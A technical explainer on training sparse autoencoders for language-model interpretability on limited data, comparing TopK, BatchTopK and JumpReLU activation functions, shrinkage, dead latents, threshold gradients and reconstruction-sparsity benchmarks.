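# Training TopK and JumpReLU sparse autoencoders on limited data: sparsity, dead latents and features that do not hold up

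## What a sparse autoencoder does and how it is judged

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, the subject model. At every layer, a language model represents each token of text (a word or a piece of a word) as a list of numbers called an activation vector. The SAE approximates that vector as a weighted sum of a few directions, drawn from a learned dictionary of thousands or millions. Researchers hope that each direction stands for something a person can recognise. SAEs are commonly used in mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out how neural networks compute their outputs.

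In one of the largest SAE training runs, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained a dictionary of 16 million directions on activations from OpenAI's GPT-4 over 40 billion tokens. In another, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained a dictionary of 34 million directions on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, including one that responds to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. A researcher with a thousandth of that data can still train an SAE and get directions out of it, but judging how far to trust them is harder.

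Each hidden unit of an SAE is called a latent and has one direction in the encoder and one in the decoder. Many papers call latents "features", but it is safer to keep that word for a property that the subject model itself represents as a direction, since a latent may not match one.

### Why single neurons respond to unrelated things

Interpreting a network one neuron at a time mostly fails, because a single neuron can respond to several unrelated properties. In the small language model studied in *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), for example, one neuron responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Such a neuron is called polysemantic, while a unit that responds to only one property is called monosemantic.

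The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions by giving each feature its own direction and letting the directions overlap. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained a small network to store five features in two dimensions and read them back through a ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. When the features were often present together, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four features in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

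Neighbouring feature directions in the pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so a feature present at strength 1 also produces a reading of cos 72°, about 0.31, on each neighbour and about −0.81 on each of the two far directions. The ReLU removes the negative readings, and a negative bias can remove the 0.31. Interference can still cause errors when several features are present at once and their readings add up, but this is rare if features are sparse, meaning that each is usually absent. Each neuron here is one axis of the plane, and at least four of the five feature directions have some component along any axis, so polysemantic neurons are unavoidable.

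Real networks have room for more features than dimensions. A space of n dimensions holds only n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular ones grows exponentially with n. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) puts the number of active features far below the number of neurons, and the number of neurons far below the total number of features.

Elhage and colleagues cautioned that it was very unclear which of their findings from toy networks would carry over to real ones. Superposition also does not account for every polysemantic neuron. Bricken and colleagues describe a model with one on/off neuron and four mutually exclusive features, each followed by a different token. If the neuron fires for only one feature, the model predicts that feature's token perfectly and otherwise splits its probability evenly among three tokens, for an average loss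 of ¾ ln 3, about 0.8. If the neuron fires for two features, the model always splits its probability between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.7. The polysemantic neuron gives the lower loss even though nothing is in superposition. Partly for this reason, the group stopped trying to build language models whose neurons each represent one feature and turned to decomposing ordinary models after training.

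### The encoder, the decoder and the original loss

If an activation is a sum of a few directions out of many, one can try to recover those directions. The dictionary has to be overcomplete, with more directions than the activation has dimensions. For a layer of 512 neurons, Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents and did most of their detailed analysis on one with 4,096. Endless combinations of directions in an overcomplete dictionary add up to the same vector, so the right ones can't be recovered without another constraint. Requiring that only a few directions be active narrows the choice.

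Write x for the activation vector, z for the list of latent activations and x̂ for the rebuilt vector. The baseline SAE is then two lines:

z = ReLU(E(x − b) + c)

x̂ = Dz + b

The encoder matrix E has one row per latent and the decoder matrix D one column per latent; b and c are learned offsets. The number that the encoder computes for a latent before the ReLU is its pre-activation. The columns of D are the dictionary, and their number is its width. Training adjusts all of these to lower a loss with two terms:

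loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₙ)

The squared error penalises inaccurate reconstruction. The L1 penalty is the sum of the latent activations, and the coefficient λ sets its weight in the loss. Ideally, the loss would penalise the number of active latents, but that number changes in discrete steps and so provides no useful gradient for training. The L1 penalty does provide one, and it drives many activations to exactly zero.

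Halving every latent activation and doubling every column of D also halves the penalty without changing the output. Bricken and colleagues prevented this by fixing each decoder column at length one; Templeton and colleagues weighted each activation in the penalty by the length of its column. Even with these fixes, a value of λ from one paper means little in another setup, because its effect depends on how the activations are scaled.

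The encoder is deliberately simple. Iterative algorithms find better sparse decompositions, but Bricken and colleagues worried that they might recover structure that the subject model, with its own simple layers, could never use. Whether a simple encoder prevents this is an open question.

### Shrinkage

The L1 penalty charges for the size of an activation as well as for its presence, so the SAE does best by reporting every activation as somewhat too small. One dimension is enough to see it. Suppose a single latent points in exactly the right direction, the true value is x, and training chooses z to minimise

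(x − z)² + λz

The derivative of the loss with respect to z is −2(x − z) + λ. Setting it to zero gives z = x − λ/2. With λ = 0.4 and x = 1, the best z is 0.8, which has a loss of 0.04 + 0.32 = 0.36, lower than the 0.4 at the correct value, z = 1. Because the shortfall is the same λ/2 at every strength, strong activations change little (5 becomes 4.8), while anything weaker than 0.2 becomes zero.

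Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, measured the effect in trained SAEs. They calculated the factor by which to divide an SAE's outputs to bring them closest to the true activations. This factor is 1 for an unbiased SAE and 0.8 in the example above. Their baseline SAEs had factors below 1, which fell further as λ rose.

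Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested whether rescaling an SAE's outputs after training would correct the shrinkage. On a one-layer language model, they froze a baseline SAE's directions and learned only a new scale and shift for each latent. This removed the shrinkage but left most of the gap in fidelity between the baseline and their improved design, apparently because the L1 penalty had also led to worse directions, which rescaling cannot repair. TopK and JumpReLU both do without the L1 penalty. TopK keeps a fixed number of the largest pre-activations, and JumpReLU zeroes pre-activations below a learned threshold.

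### The basic measures

L0 measures sparsity as the average number of latents active per input. If three tokens activate 10, 20 and 30 latents, L0 is 20. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (Li, 2026) examines public SAEs for Pythia-70M, a small open language model. Each SAE activates 16 of its 32,768 latents on each token. Templeton and colleagues report fewer than 300 active latents per token for each of their dictionaries, the smallest of which has about a million latents.

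Reconstruction error is the squared distance between x and x̂. If an SAE reconstructs an activation of (3, 4) as (3, 3), the error is 1. This error depends on the scale of the activations, so researchers usually divide it by the error of always predicting the mean activation. If the mean is (0, 0), that error is 25, and the normalised error is 1/25, or 0.04. For a whole dataset, they sum each error over all activations before dividing. The result is the fraction of variance unexplained, and one minus it is the explained variance, which is 96% in this example. Li tested the public Pythia-70M SAEs on text held out from the training of Li's own SAEs and measured unexplained fractions of 0.125 at layer 3 and 0.148 at layer 4, or roughly 87% and 85% explained variance. Templeton and colleagues report explained variance of at least 65%.

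A small error can still fall on whatever the subject model needs most. Loss recovered tests for this by putting x̂ in place of x inside the running model and measuring how much worse it predicts the next token. The scale runs from 0%, for predictions as bad as when the activation is replaced by zeros, to 100%, for predictions as good as the original model's:

loss recovered = 1 − (loss with SAE − original loss) / (loss with zeros − original loss)

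The percentage of loss recovered can make an SAE look much better than it is, because it depends on how much the loss rises when the activations are zeroed. Rajamanoharan and colleagues report these losses for Gemma-7B, an open model from Google whose original loss is 2.54. At layer 20, zeroing the residual stream, the main vector that passes from layer to layer, raises the loss to 19.59. Zeroing only the output of that layer's MLP, one of the components that write into the stream, raises it to 2.69. An SAE that adds 0.1 to the loss would therefore recover 99.4% in the residual stream but only 31% at the MLP output. Gao and colleagues found that even a high percentage can hide a large drop in performance. Their 16-million-latent SAE recovered 98.2%, yet GPT-4 with the SAE inserted predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute. The plain increase in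 loss is easier to compare across layers.

A dead latent is one that never fires within a chosen window, commonly ten million tokens. Over that window, Templeton and colleagues found about 2% of latents dead in their dictionary of one million, 35% at four million and 65% at 34 million. Bricken and colleagues used a window of 12,500 training steps, which at their batch size is about 102 million activations. In *Beyond Token Scale* (2026), a latent qualifies for revival after five million tokens without firing, while the health check uses a window of ten million.

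The choice of window matters because many latents are nearly dead. In one of their dictionaries, Bricken and colleagues found a cluster of latents that each fired on about one token in ten million, and almost none of the latents in such clusters were interpretable. If firings are independent, a latent with that rate has a 90% chance of counting as dead over one million tokens, 37% over ten million, and less than 0.01% over 102 million. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark built on synthetic data, also reports that some of the latents it counts as dead do fire, but far too rarely for the window to catch. Two papers' death rates are therefore comparable only if their windows match, and a dictionary with a low death rate over a long window may still contain many useless latents.

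None of these numbers measures whether a latent means anything. The standard example of a monosemantic latent is one that Bricken and colleagues found for Arabic script. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent fires. That share rises from 25% when the latent is barely active to 98% when it is highly active. The latent also misses some Arabic text, such as certain instances of the prefix "al-", where another latent fires instead. The neuron whose activity tracks the latent most closely responds to a mixture of non-English languages, which would make a latent polysemantic. Bricken and colleagues chose this example because it was easy to check, so it shows that monosemantic latents exist but not how common they are.

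Bricken and colleagues looked for a single number to summarise the quality of an SAE and found none that satisfied them. Gao and colleagues use an extreme case to show that good scores on both sparsity and reconstruction are not enough. An infinitely wide dictionary could hold a separate direction for every possible activation and reconstruct each one perfectly with a single latent, but nobody would learn anything from it.

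### Three meanings of "small"

An SAE training run can be small because it uses few distinct activations, takes few steps, or has a narrow dictionary. In the large runs, the amount of data and the number of steps are hard to separate. Bricken and colleagues trained for a million steps of 8,192 activations each, just over eight billion in all, without repeating any. Templeton and colleagues also made a single pass through their data, so more steps meant more data.

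With limited data, a training run can have many steps but few distinct activations. Ten million activations at the same batch size last for about 1,220 steps. A hundred passes over them give 122,000 steps, which allows more time for optimisation but adds no new examples. A feature that occurs once in ten million tokens will appear about once in such a sample, regardless of the number of passes.

Differences in width also make SAEs harder to compare. Li also trained SAEs on about 200 million activations, against 8.2 billion tokens for the public Pythia-70M SAEs. Li's left fractions of 0.109 and 0.155 of the variance unexplained at the two layers, about as much as the public ones. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training data, because Li's dictionaries are half as wide and use 32 latents per token instead of 16, and using more latents per token makes reconstruction easier.

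In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) tried to vary only the amount of data. They kept the width and the number of steps fixed and retained between 1% and 100% of the activations from a run designed for 500 million tokens. They also write that each retained activation is used once, which is hard to reconcile with a fixed number of steps unless the batches shrink, so the amount of data may not be the only thing that changed. Reconstruction was close to the full run's with much less data, but the match between individual latents kept improving as data was added.

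That gap affects the order of steps in a small run. The activation function comes first because it determines how one controls sparsity. The sparsity level comes next, since reconstruction errors are comparable only at a similar L0. Then the latents have to stay alive, or the dictionary is narrower than its nominal width. Asking how much data the remaining latents need makes sense only after that. Testing whether the features reappear in another run comes last and needs a separate experiment, because the loss doesn't measure it.

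## How TopK, BatchTopK and JumpReLU choose which latents fire

With a ReLU, the same number determines whether a latent fires and how strongly. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024), which introduced JumpReLU SAEs, describes the problem this causes. A latent's pre-activation may be high when its feature is present and low, but often still above zero, when the feature is absent. The latent then fires on many inputs that lack the feature. Lowering the encoder's offset prevents this, but it also lowers the high values by the same amount, so the SAE underestimates the feature wherever it occurs.

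TopK, BatchTopK and JumpReLU separate the choice of which latents fire from how strongly they fire. Each uses a test to pick the latents, then passes their pre-activations on unchanged. For example, an SAE with four latents might give token A pre-activations of 4.0, 2.5, 0.6 and 0.3, and token B pre-activations of 1.2, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2.

| Activation function | Token A | Token B |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU, offsets lowered by 0.5 | 3.5, 2.0, 0.1 | 0.7 |
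| TopK, k = 2 | 4.0, 2.5 | 1.2, 0.4 |
| BatchTopK, average of 2 | 4.0, 2.5, 0.6 | 1.2 |
| JumpReLU, threshold 0.5 | 4.0, 2.5, 0.6 | 1.2 |

The lowered ReLU picks the same latents as JumpReLU but makes each of them 0.5 too small. TopK keeps two latents per token, so it keeps a 0.4 on token B and drops a 0.6 on token A. BatchTopK and JumpReLU pick the same latents here only because JumpReLU's threshold of 0.5 happens to lie between the fourth and fifth largest of the eight numbers. BatchTopK sets its cut-off by ranking the numbers, while JumpReLU learns its threshold during training.

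### TopK

Write u for the list of pre-activations and dᵢ for latent i's column of the decoder. The TopK SAE is then:

u = E(x − b) + c

zᵢ = uᵢ if uᵢ is among the k largest, and 0 otherwise

loss = ‖x − x̂‖²

TopK has no sparsity penalty and no λ to tune, because k fixes the number of active latents. Gao and colleagues leave the offset c out of their formula. In their tests, training without it converged slightly more slowly but reached the same final error. Their code also sets any negative values among the k largest pre-activations to zero, which hardly matters because those k are almost always positive.

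In a training step, the encoder computes every pre-activation, TopK selects k of them for each token, and the decoder rebuilds the activation from those k. Let r = x − x̂ be the part that the reconstruction misses. For a selected latent, the gradients are:

∂loss/∂uᵢ = −2 dᵢ·r

∂loss/∂dᵢ = −2 zᵢ r

If dᵢ points towards the missing part, dᵢ·r is positive and gradient descent raises the pre-activation by changing latent i's encoder row and its entry in c. It also turns the decoder column towards r. For every latent outside the top k, the gradients for the pre-activation and the decoder column are both zero. The shared offset b receives a gradient from every token.

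With k = 32 and a width of 32,768, one token therefore trains only one latent in 1,024. Gao and colleagues skip the multiplications that involve inactive latents, which in theory cuts computation by up to a factor of six. The encoder's forward pass is the only large operation that still covers the whole dictionary. But a latent that never reaches the top k gets no gradient from the reconstruction loss, so dead latents need a separate remedy such as AuxK, an extra loss that trains them on the remaining error.

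The selection gets no gradient either. The loss jumps when one latent displaces another in the top k, but a small change in the pre-activations usually leaves the selected set unchanged. Backpropagation, the standard method for computing gradients, treats that set as fixed. On token A, the latent at 0.6 gets no gradient from the error it could have removed. The encoder learns to rank latents well only indirectly, by improving those that already rank highly.

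### BatchTopK and its conversion to a global threshold

Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, removed TopK's requirement that exactly k latents fire for each token. BatchTopK ranks all the pre-activations in a batch of n tokens together and keeps the n × k largest. The reconstruction loss and the gradient formulas stay the same, but a token may train more or fewer than k latents. The average number of latents per token can also be a fraction. For example, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, trained BatchTopK SAEs with an L0 of 1.8 on synthetic data.

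In one BatchTopK SAE that Bussmann and colleagues examined, some tokens activated a single latent and others more than 80. Many of the tokens with few active latents were the marker that opens each text, whose activation carries little information about the text. TopK would have activated k latents for that marker, as for any other token.

The drawback of BatchTopK is that a token's active latents depend on the rest of its batch. Suppose token B shares its batch with a token C, whose pre-activations are 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, instead of with token A. The four largest values are now 1.2, 0.4 and 0.3 from B and 0.3 from C, so B keeps three latents instead of one. The cut-off varies much less in a batch of thousands of tokens, but it would still be awkward to use an SAE whose active latents for a sentence depend on unrelated text.

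Bussmann and colleagues therefore replace the ranking with a single threshold after training. For each of a number of batches, they record the smallest positive activation that survives, and they average these values:

θ = average over batches of the smallest positive activation

If the smallest activation kept is 0.6 in the batch of A and B and 0.4 in another batch, θ is their average, 0.5. A latent then fires whenever its pre-activation exceeds 0.5, whatever else is in the batch. The result is a JumpReLU SAE in which all latents share one threshold, which is not trained by gradient descent. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) follows the same procedure, using exact ranking during training and a threshold estimated from training statistics at inference.

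After conversion, L0 is no longer fixed at k. If new text produces larger pre-activations than the training text did, more latents will cross the threshold. The L0 reported for a converted SAE should therefore be measured on held-out data with the threshold in place.

The same conversion works less well for an SAE trained with ordinary TopK. *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (2026) notes that a TopK SAE with a fixed threshold matches the original in average L0 but not token by token. In the two-token example, a threshold of 0.5 gives an average of two latents, but token A gets three and token B gets one, whereas TopK training gave every token the same number. Gao and colleagues found that a fixed threshold reconstructed as well as TopK when it gave an L0 below the training value of k, but worse when it gave an L0 above it. The difference almost disappeared when they trained on the sum of two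 TopK losses, one at k and one at 4k with an eighth of the weight.

### JumpReLU and the gradient of its threshold

JumpReLU gives each latent a threshold θᵢ of its own and learns it during training:

zᵢ = uᵢ if uᵢ > θᵢ, and 0 otherwise

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (number of active latents)

JumpReLU's penalty counts active latents and ignores how large their activations are, so it causes no shrinkage. The encoder, decoder and offsets receive ordinary gradients from the reconstruction error, as in TopK. In the original version, the penalty gives gradients only to the thresholds.

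An individual token gives the threshold no usable gradient. In the example, moving the threshold from 0.50 to 0.55 changes nothing on either token, so the loss stays the same. Moving it past 0.6 switches off a latent on token A, and the loss jumps. The loss's derivative with respect to the threshold is therefore zero almost everywhere and undefined at the jumps.

Averaged over the whole distribution of activations, however, the loss changes smoothly. Raise one latent's threshold from θ to θ + δ, where δ is tiny. The only tokens affected are those whose pre-activation lies in between. If p is the probability density of the latent's pre-activations, these tokens make up a fraction p(θ)δ of the data. On each of them the latent stops firing, which saves λ but removes θd from the reconstruction. If r is the missing part while the latent still fires, the squared error goes from ‖r‖² to ‖r + θd‖²,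 an increase of

I = 2θ d·r + θ²‖d‖²

Rajamanoharan and colleagues write this more compactly as I = 2θ d·(x − x̂), where x̂ includes half of the latent's contribution. Multiplying the net change, I − λ, by the fraction of tokens affected and dividing by δ gives the gradient:

d(expected loss)/dθ = (E[I | u = θ] − λ) × p(θ)

Here E[I | u = θ] is the average of I over tokens whose pre-activation is exactly at the threshold. If borderline activations reduce the error by more than λ on average, the gradient is positive and gradient descent lowers the threshold, so more of them fire. If they reduce it by less than λ, the threshold rises. It settles where the average reduction equals λ. If p(θ) is zero, no pre-activations lie near the threshold, so it does not move.

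In the simplest case, a latent has a decoder column of length one and accounts for its part of the activation exactly. Then r is zero and I = θ², so the threshold settles at √λ. With λ = 0.25, the threshold is 0.5, as in the example. Keeping an activation of 0.6 lowers the loss because it removes an error of 0.36 for a penalty of 0.25, while keeping one of 0.4 raises the loss because it removes an error of only 0.16 for the same penalty.

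In *AbsTopK*, Zhu, Khalili and Zhu (2025) derive the same threshold from classical sparse coding, which searches for the best sparse combination of directions from a fixed dictionary. They show that one step of a standard iterative sparse coding algorithm has the form of an SAE encoder. A penalty on the number of active latents yields JumpReLU, a hard limit of k yields TopK, and an L1 penalty yields a ReLU that subtracts a constant. Their JumpReLU threshold is √(2λ) because they halve the squared error in the loss. The full algorithm would take many steps to correct for overlaps between directions, but an SAE takes only one. In a trained dictionary the directions do overlap, r is rarely zero, and the best threshold differs from latent to latent.

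A fixed λ sets the price of an active latent, and L0 follows from it. To aim for a particular L0 instead, Rajamanoharan and colleagues also trained with the penalty

λ × (active latents / target − 1)²

and ended close to their targets. As written, this penalty applies to each token separately. In the example, JumpReLU activates three latents on A and one on B, so with a target of two the average is exactly right, but each token still incurs a penalty of 0.25λ. Like TopK, the penalty discourages uneven allocation, though less rigidly.

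Training towards a target L0 also controls sparsity less reliably than fixing k. *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes JumpReLU SAEs trained towards an L0 of 256 with random noise added to the pre-activations. At the two highest noise levels, L0 fell to 122 and 203 because the noise pushed pre-activations below the thresholds faster than the penalty could lower the thresholds. At another noise level, L0 ended 30% above the target. TopK and BatchTopK stayed at 256 by construction.

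### Estimating that gradient from a batch

The formula for the threshold's gradient needs a density and an average over tokens exactly at the threshold, neither of which is known. Rajamanoharan and colleagues estimate both with a straight-through estimator, which leaves the forward pass alone and substitutes an artificial derivative during backpropagation. They choose a small bandwidth ε and define, for tokens whose pre-activation lies within ε/2 of the threshold,

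derivative of z with respect to θ = −θ/ε

derivative of the active-latent count with respect to θ = −1/ε

Outside that window both are zero. The derivative of the squared error with respect to z is −2 d·(x − x̂), which equals −I/θ. By the chain rule, a token inside the window therefore contributes (−I/θ)(−θ/ε) − λ/ε, or (I − λ)/ε. If m of the N tokens in a batch fall inside the window, the batch gradient is

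(average of I − λ over those m tokens) × m/(Nε)

The last factor is the share of tokens in the window divided by the window's width, which is a kernel density estimate with bandwidth ε. The artificial derivatives therefore estimate the true gradient of the expected loss. A wide window adds bias because it includes tokens far from the threshold, while a narrow one adds noise because it includes few tokens.

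Rajamanoharan and colleagues tried several bandwidths and settled on 0.001, for activations scaled to a mean squared length of one. Replacing the sharp-edged window with smoother ones made little difference to the results. They trained on batches of 4,096 tokens, and some simple arithmetic shows how little of each batch reaches a given threshold. If the density at the threshold is 0.1, the expected number of tokens in the window is

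4,096 × 0.1 × 0.001 ≈ 0.4

This is a calculation from an assumed density, not a reported finding. The true density varies widely between latents and is much higher for thresholds near zero, where many small pre-activations fall. At a density of 0.1, about two batches in three would contain no token that helps train the threshold. A run of ten million activations would supply about 1,000 such tokens, and the eight billion tokens that Rajamanoharan and colleagues used would supply about 800,000.

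Each of these tokens also gives a noisy signal about where the threshold should go. In the simple case above, with λ = 0.25 and the threshold already at its best value of 0.5, a token just above the threshold is reconstructed perfectly, so its I is 0 and its contribution is proportional to −0.25, which pushes the threshold up. A token just below the threshold leaves an error, so its I is 0.5 and its contribution is proportional to +0.25, which pushes the threshold down by the same amount. The average over many tokens is zero, as it should be when the threshold is at its best value.

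The learning rate also limits how far thresholds can move in a short run. The original recipe trains the logarithm of each threshold, which keeps the threshold positive. It starts each threshold at 0.001 and uses a learning rate of 0.00007. The optimiser, Adam, rescales gradients so that a parameter moves on average by no more than about the learning rate per step. At that rate, a tenfold increase in a threshold takes at least 33,000 steps, or about 135 million tokens. In ten million tokens, a threshold could rise by about a fifth. These figures are also calculated rather than measured, but they suggest that the published settings are a poor starting point for a small run.

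*Anthropic's JumpReLU training method is really good*, a LessWrong post that accompanies Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's paper, also describes the original JumpReLU training method as very hard to use. For the first billion tokens or more, L0 barely fell and raising the sparsity coefficient seemed to have no effect. A successful run took about two billion tokens, and the method never worked on toy models. These are one practitioner's impressions of code in public libraries, without a controlled comparison. Other groups have made JumpReLU work at scale. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) adopted it for the Qwen3 models, and *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* describes a public collection of JumpReLU models trained with a quadratic L0 penalty and a further penalty on latents that fire too often.

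BatchTopK avoids the estimation problem by setting its cut-off from a ranking of the whole batch. The cut-off is available from the first step and does not depend on a few borderline tokens, but all latents have to share it.

### Anthropic's 2025 changes

Anthropic's interpretability team published a revised recipe in *Circuits Updates* (Conerly, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025). It keeps the JumpReLU function and the straight-through estimator but changes the penalty, the bandwidth, the starting point and the schedule.

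The new sparsity penalty, summed over latents, is

λ × tanh(4 × activation × length of the decoder column)

Tanh rises steeply from zero and levels off at one. If the activation times the column length is 0.1, the penalty is 0.38λ. At 0.5 it is 0.96λ, and from 1 upwards it is practically λ. The penalty therefore counts strong activations and barely shrinks them, while for weak ones it depends on size, as L1 does. This gives it an ordinary gradient, which Conerly and colleagues let reach all the parameters, so the encoder can learn to keep a weak latent from firing without relying on the threshold to do so.

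Conerly and colleagues use a bandwidth of 2, but their activations are on a different scale, with an average length of √n for a subject model with n dimensions. If n is 4,096, that length is 64, and the original bandwidth of 0.001 corresponds to 0.064 on the new scale, so the new window is about 31 times as wide. The batches are also eight times as large, at 32,768 tokens. The latent that received 0.4 informative tokens per batch under the original settings would now receive about 100 if the density were roughly constant across the window, but it may well not be. The logarithm of the threshold starts at 0.1, so the threshold starts at about 1.1 and the window runs from 0.1 to 2.1, which includes activations far from the threshold. Compared with the original settings, these increase bias but greatly reduce noise.

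Training starts with about 10,000 latents active on each input, because the initial encoder offsets make each latent fire on a fraction 10,000/m of inputs, where m is the width. The coefficient λ rises linearly from zero to a default of 20 over the whole run. In the original recipe, it reached its full value after 10,000 steps, or about 40 million tokens. The learning rate, 0.0002 by default, falls to zero over the last fifth of training. Training also includes a small loss on latents that do not fire, meant to keep latents alive.

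Some of these settings do not suit a small run. A dictionary of 4,096 latents cannot have 10,000 active at once, and ten million activations fill only 305 batches of the recommended size. The choice of bandwidth also depends on the data. *SynthSAEBench* sets both the bandwidth and the initial threshold to 1.0 for its synthetic activations. It also adjusts the sparsity coefficient automatically during training to reach a chosen L0.

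Conerly and colleagues did not test most of their changes one at a time, and they present the recipe as a starting point. The best outside evidence comes from Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, who used it on synthetic data with an average of 11 features present at a time. L0 settled near 11 over a wide range of coefficients, even though no target L0 was set. The LessWrong post also reports that L0 responds to the coefficient as it does in an L1-trained SAE and that training no longer needs a huge number of tokens. Neither source shows which of the changes is responsible.

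Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also compared thresholds on Google's Gemma-2-2b after training on a billion tokens. The global threshold of their BatchTopK SAEs fell as L0 rose, as expected, since a lower threshold lets more latents fire. The average JumpReLU threshold was much lower and rose slightly with L0, perhaps to compensate for encoder offsets that were also rising. The gap between the two is hard to interpret because Anthropic's recipe lets the decoder columns change length, which affects the scale of the activations. The spread of JumpReLU thresholds across latents is more informative. It was wider at higher L0, which suggests that no single cut-off suited all the latents.

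### What each function assumes about the data

A selection rule can isolate a concept only if the rule fits how the subject model arranges that concept. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) derives what each rule requires from the region of activation space where a given latent fires.

A ReLU or JumpReLU latent fires on everything on one side of a flat boundary, so it can be specific to a concept only if such a boundary separates that concept from all others. No flat boundary can do this when the concept lies near the origin and others surround it farther out, because any side that contains the inner concept also contains at least part of the outer ones.

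In a TopK autoencoder, a latent fires on a token if its pre-activation is among the k largest. If the encoder has no offsets, doubling the length of an activation doubles every pre-activation and leaves their ranking unchanged, so only the activation's direction determines which latents fire. TopK therefore assumes that concepts differ in angle. It also assumes that every concept needs the same number of latents, because k latents are selected for every token.

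Hindupur and colleagues tested these predictions on clusters of artificial data, each representing one concept. In two dimensions, they placed some clusters near the origin, where no straight line could separate them from the rest, and others farther out. They scored each latent by F1, which is 1 if the latent fires on every example of a concept and on nothing else. ReLU and JumpReLU reached 1 on a separable cluster but never exceeded 0.5 on an inseparable one. TopK scored about the same on both, and not especially well on either. Its more flexible regions therefore helped less than the theory might suggest.

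In another test, five clusters in a 128-dimensional space varied along 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions. TopK explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when k exceeded the cluster's dimension, so no small k worked for all five. ReLU and JumpReLU used more latents on clusters with more dimensions and stayed under the same error limit for nearly all the clusters. The result was similar for a small transformer trained on an artificial grammar, where different parts of speech needed different values of k.

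Hindupur and colleagues restricted these tests to concepts that exclude one another, while a language model's activation usually combines many features at once, so it is uncertain how far the failures carry over. They did not test BatchTopK, but its form implies that, once converted, it has the same flat boundaries as JumpReLU and can vary the number of latents per token. That number ranged from one to more than 80 in Bussmann and colleagues' SAE, which suggests that the flexibility matters on real text. The range shows that uneven allocation helps reconstruction, but not that the tokens contain that many features.

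All three functions also represent a feature as either absent or present in a positive amount. Zhu and colleagues argue that many properties run in two opposite directions, such as male and female or positive and negative sentiment. A standard SAE needs a separate latent for each direction. Their alternative, AbsTopK, keeps the k pre-activations with the largest absolute values, along with their signs. In sentence pairs that differed in a single word, one of its latents was positive for "man" and negative for "woman". Using separate latents has a further disadvantage when data is limited, because a latent learns only from the tokens on which it fires, so each one-sided latent gets only some of the examples that a single two-sided latent could use.

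## Sparsity against reconstruction: what has been measured and how to set the level

Reconstruction errors are comparable only at a similar L0, so researchers compare two activation functions by training SAEs with each at several levels of sparsity and plotting the error against L0. The function with the lower curve has the better trade-off. Most papers that propose a new kind of SAE rely mainly on such plots, although an SAE with a better trade-off does not always have better features.

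### Comparisons of the activation functions

The 2024 papers that brought TopK, JumpReLU and BatchTopK to language models each compared the new function with its predecessors.

| Study | Subject model | Width | Best reconstruction at a given L0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | GPT-2 small and GPT-4 | 32,768 | TopK, about level with Gated |
| Rajamanoharan and colleagues | Gemma 2 9B | about 131,000 | JumpReLU, level with TopK or slightly ahead |
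| Bussmann and colleagues | GPT-2 small | 3,072 to 24,576 | BatchTopK |
| Bussmann and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B | 16,384 | BatchTopK |

Each group found that its own activation function performed best or tied for best, which is a reason to give small differences little weight.

The gap between TopK and the older ReLU design is the best established. Gao and colleagues found that at an L0 of 128 it widened as dictionaries grew. To test how much of the gap comes from shrinkage, they kept the latents each SAE had selected and searched for the activations that would reconstruct best. Activations rose on average in the ReLU SAE but not in the TopK SAE, as expected if shrinkage affects only the ReLU SAE. But correcting the activations closed only part of the gap, so TopK must also learn better directions or select better latents.

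The newer functions are much closer to one another. Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained SAEs on the residual stream, MLP outputs and attention outputs at layers 9, 20 and 31. JumpReLU reconstructed better than Gated SAEs, an earlier design with a separate gate that decides which latents fire, and at least as well as TopK. JumpReLU and TopK produced more latents that fire on over 10% of tokens than Gated SAEs did. Such latents were harder to interpret but made up less than 0.06% of the dictionary, or fewer than 80 latents. Human and automated raters found randomly chosen latents from the three designs about equally interpretable.

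Bussmann and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 2B, using a billion tokens and setting k to 16, 32 or 64. BatchTopK reconstructed better than TopK on both models. On GPT-2 small, it also beat JumpReLU in squared error and next-token loss. On Gemma 2 2B, BatchTopK had lower squared error than JumpReLU at every k, but JumpReLU degraded the model's predictions less at 32 and 64. The comparison may understate JumpReLU's performance, because a billion tokens may be too few for its original training method.

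Later benchmarks compare the designs under common training conditions. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) trained more than 200 SAEs of seven designs for *SAEBench*, using Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-160M, widths of roughly 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000, and L0 values from 20 to 1,000. In the widest Gemma dictionaries, the designs differed clearly when L0 was below 100. BatchTopK preserved the model's predictions best, followed by TopK, JumpReLU and Gated SAEs, with ReLU last. At L0 between 100 and 500, the first four designs were about equal. On the synthetic data of *SynthSAEBench*, JumpReLU and BatchTopK were nearly equal in both reconstruction and the quality of their latents.

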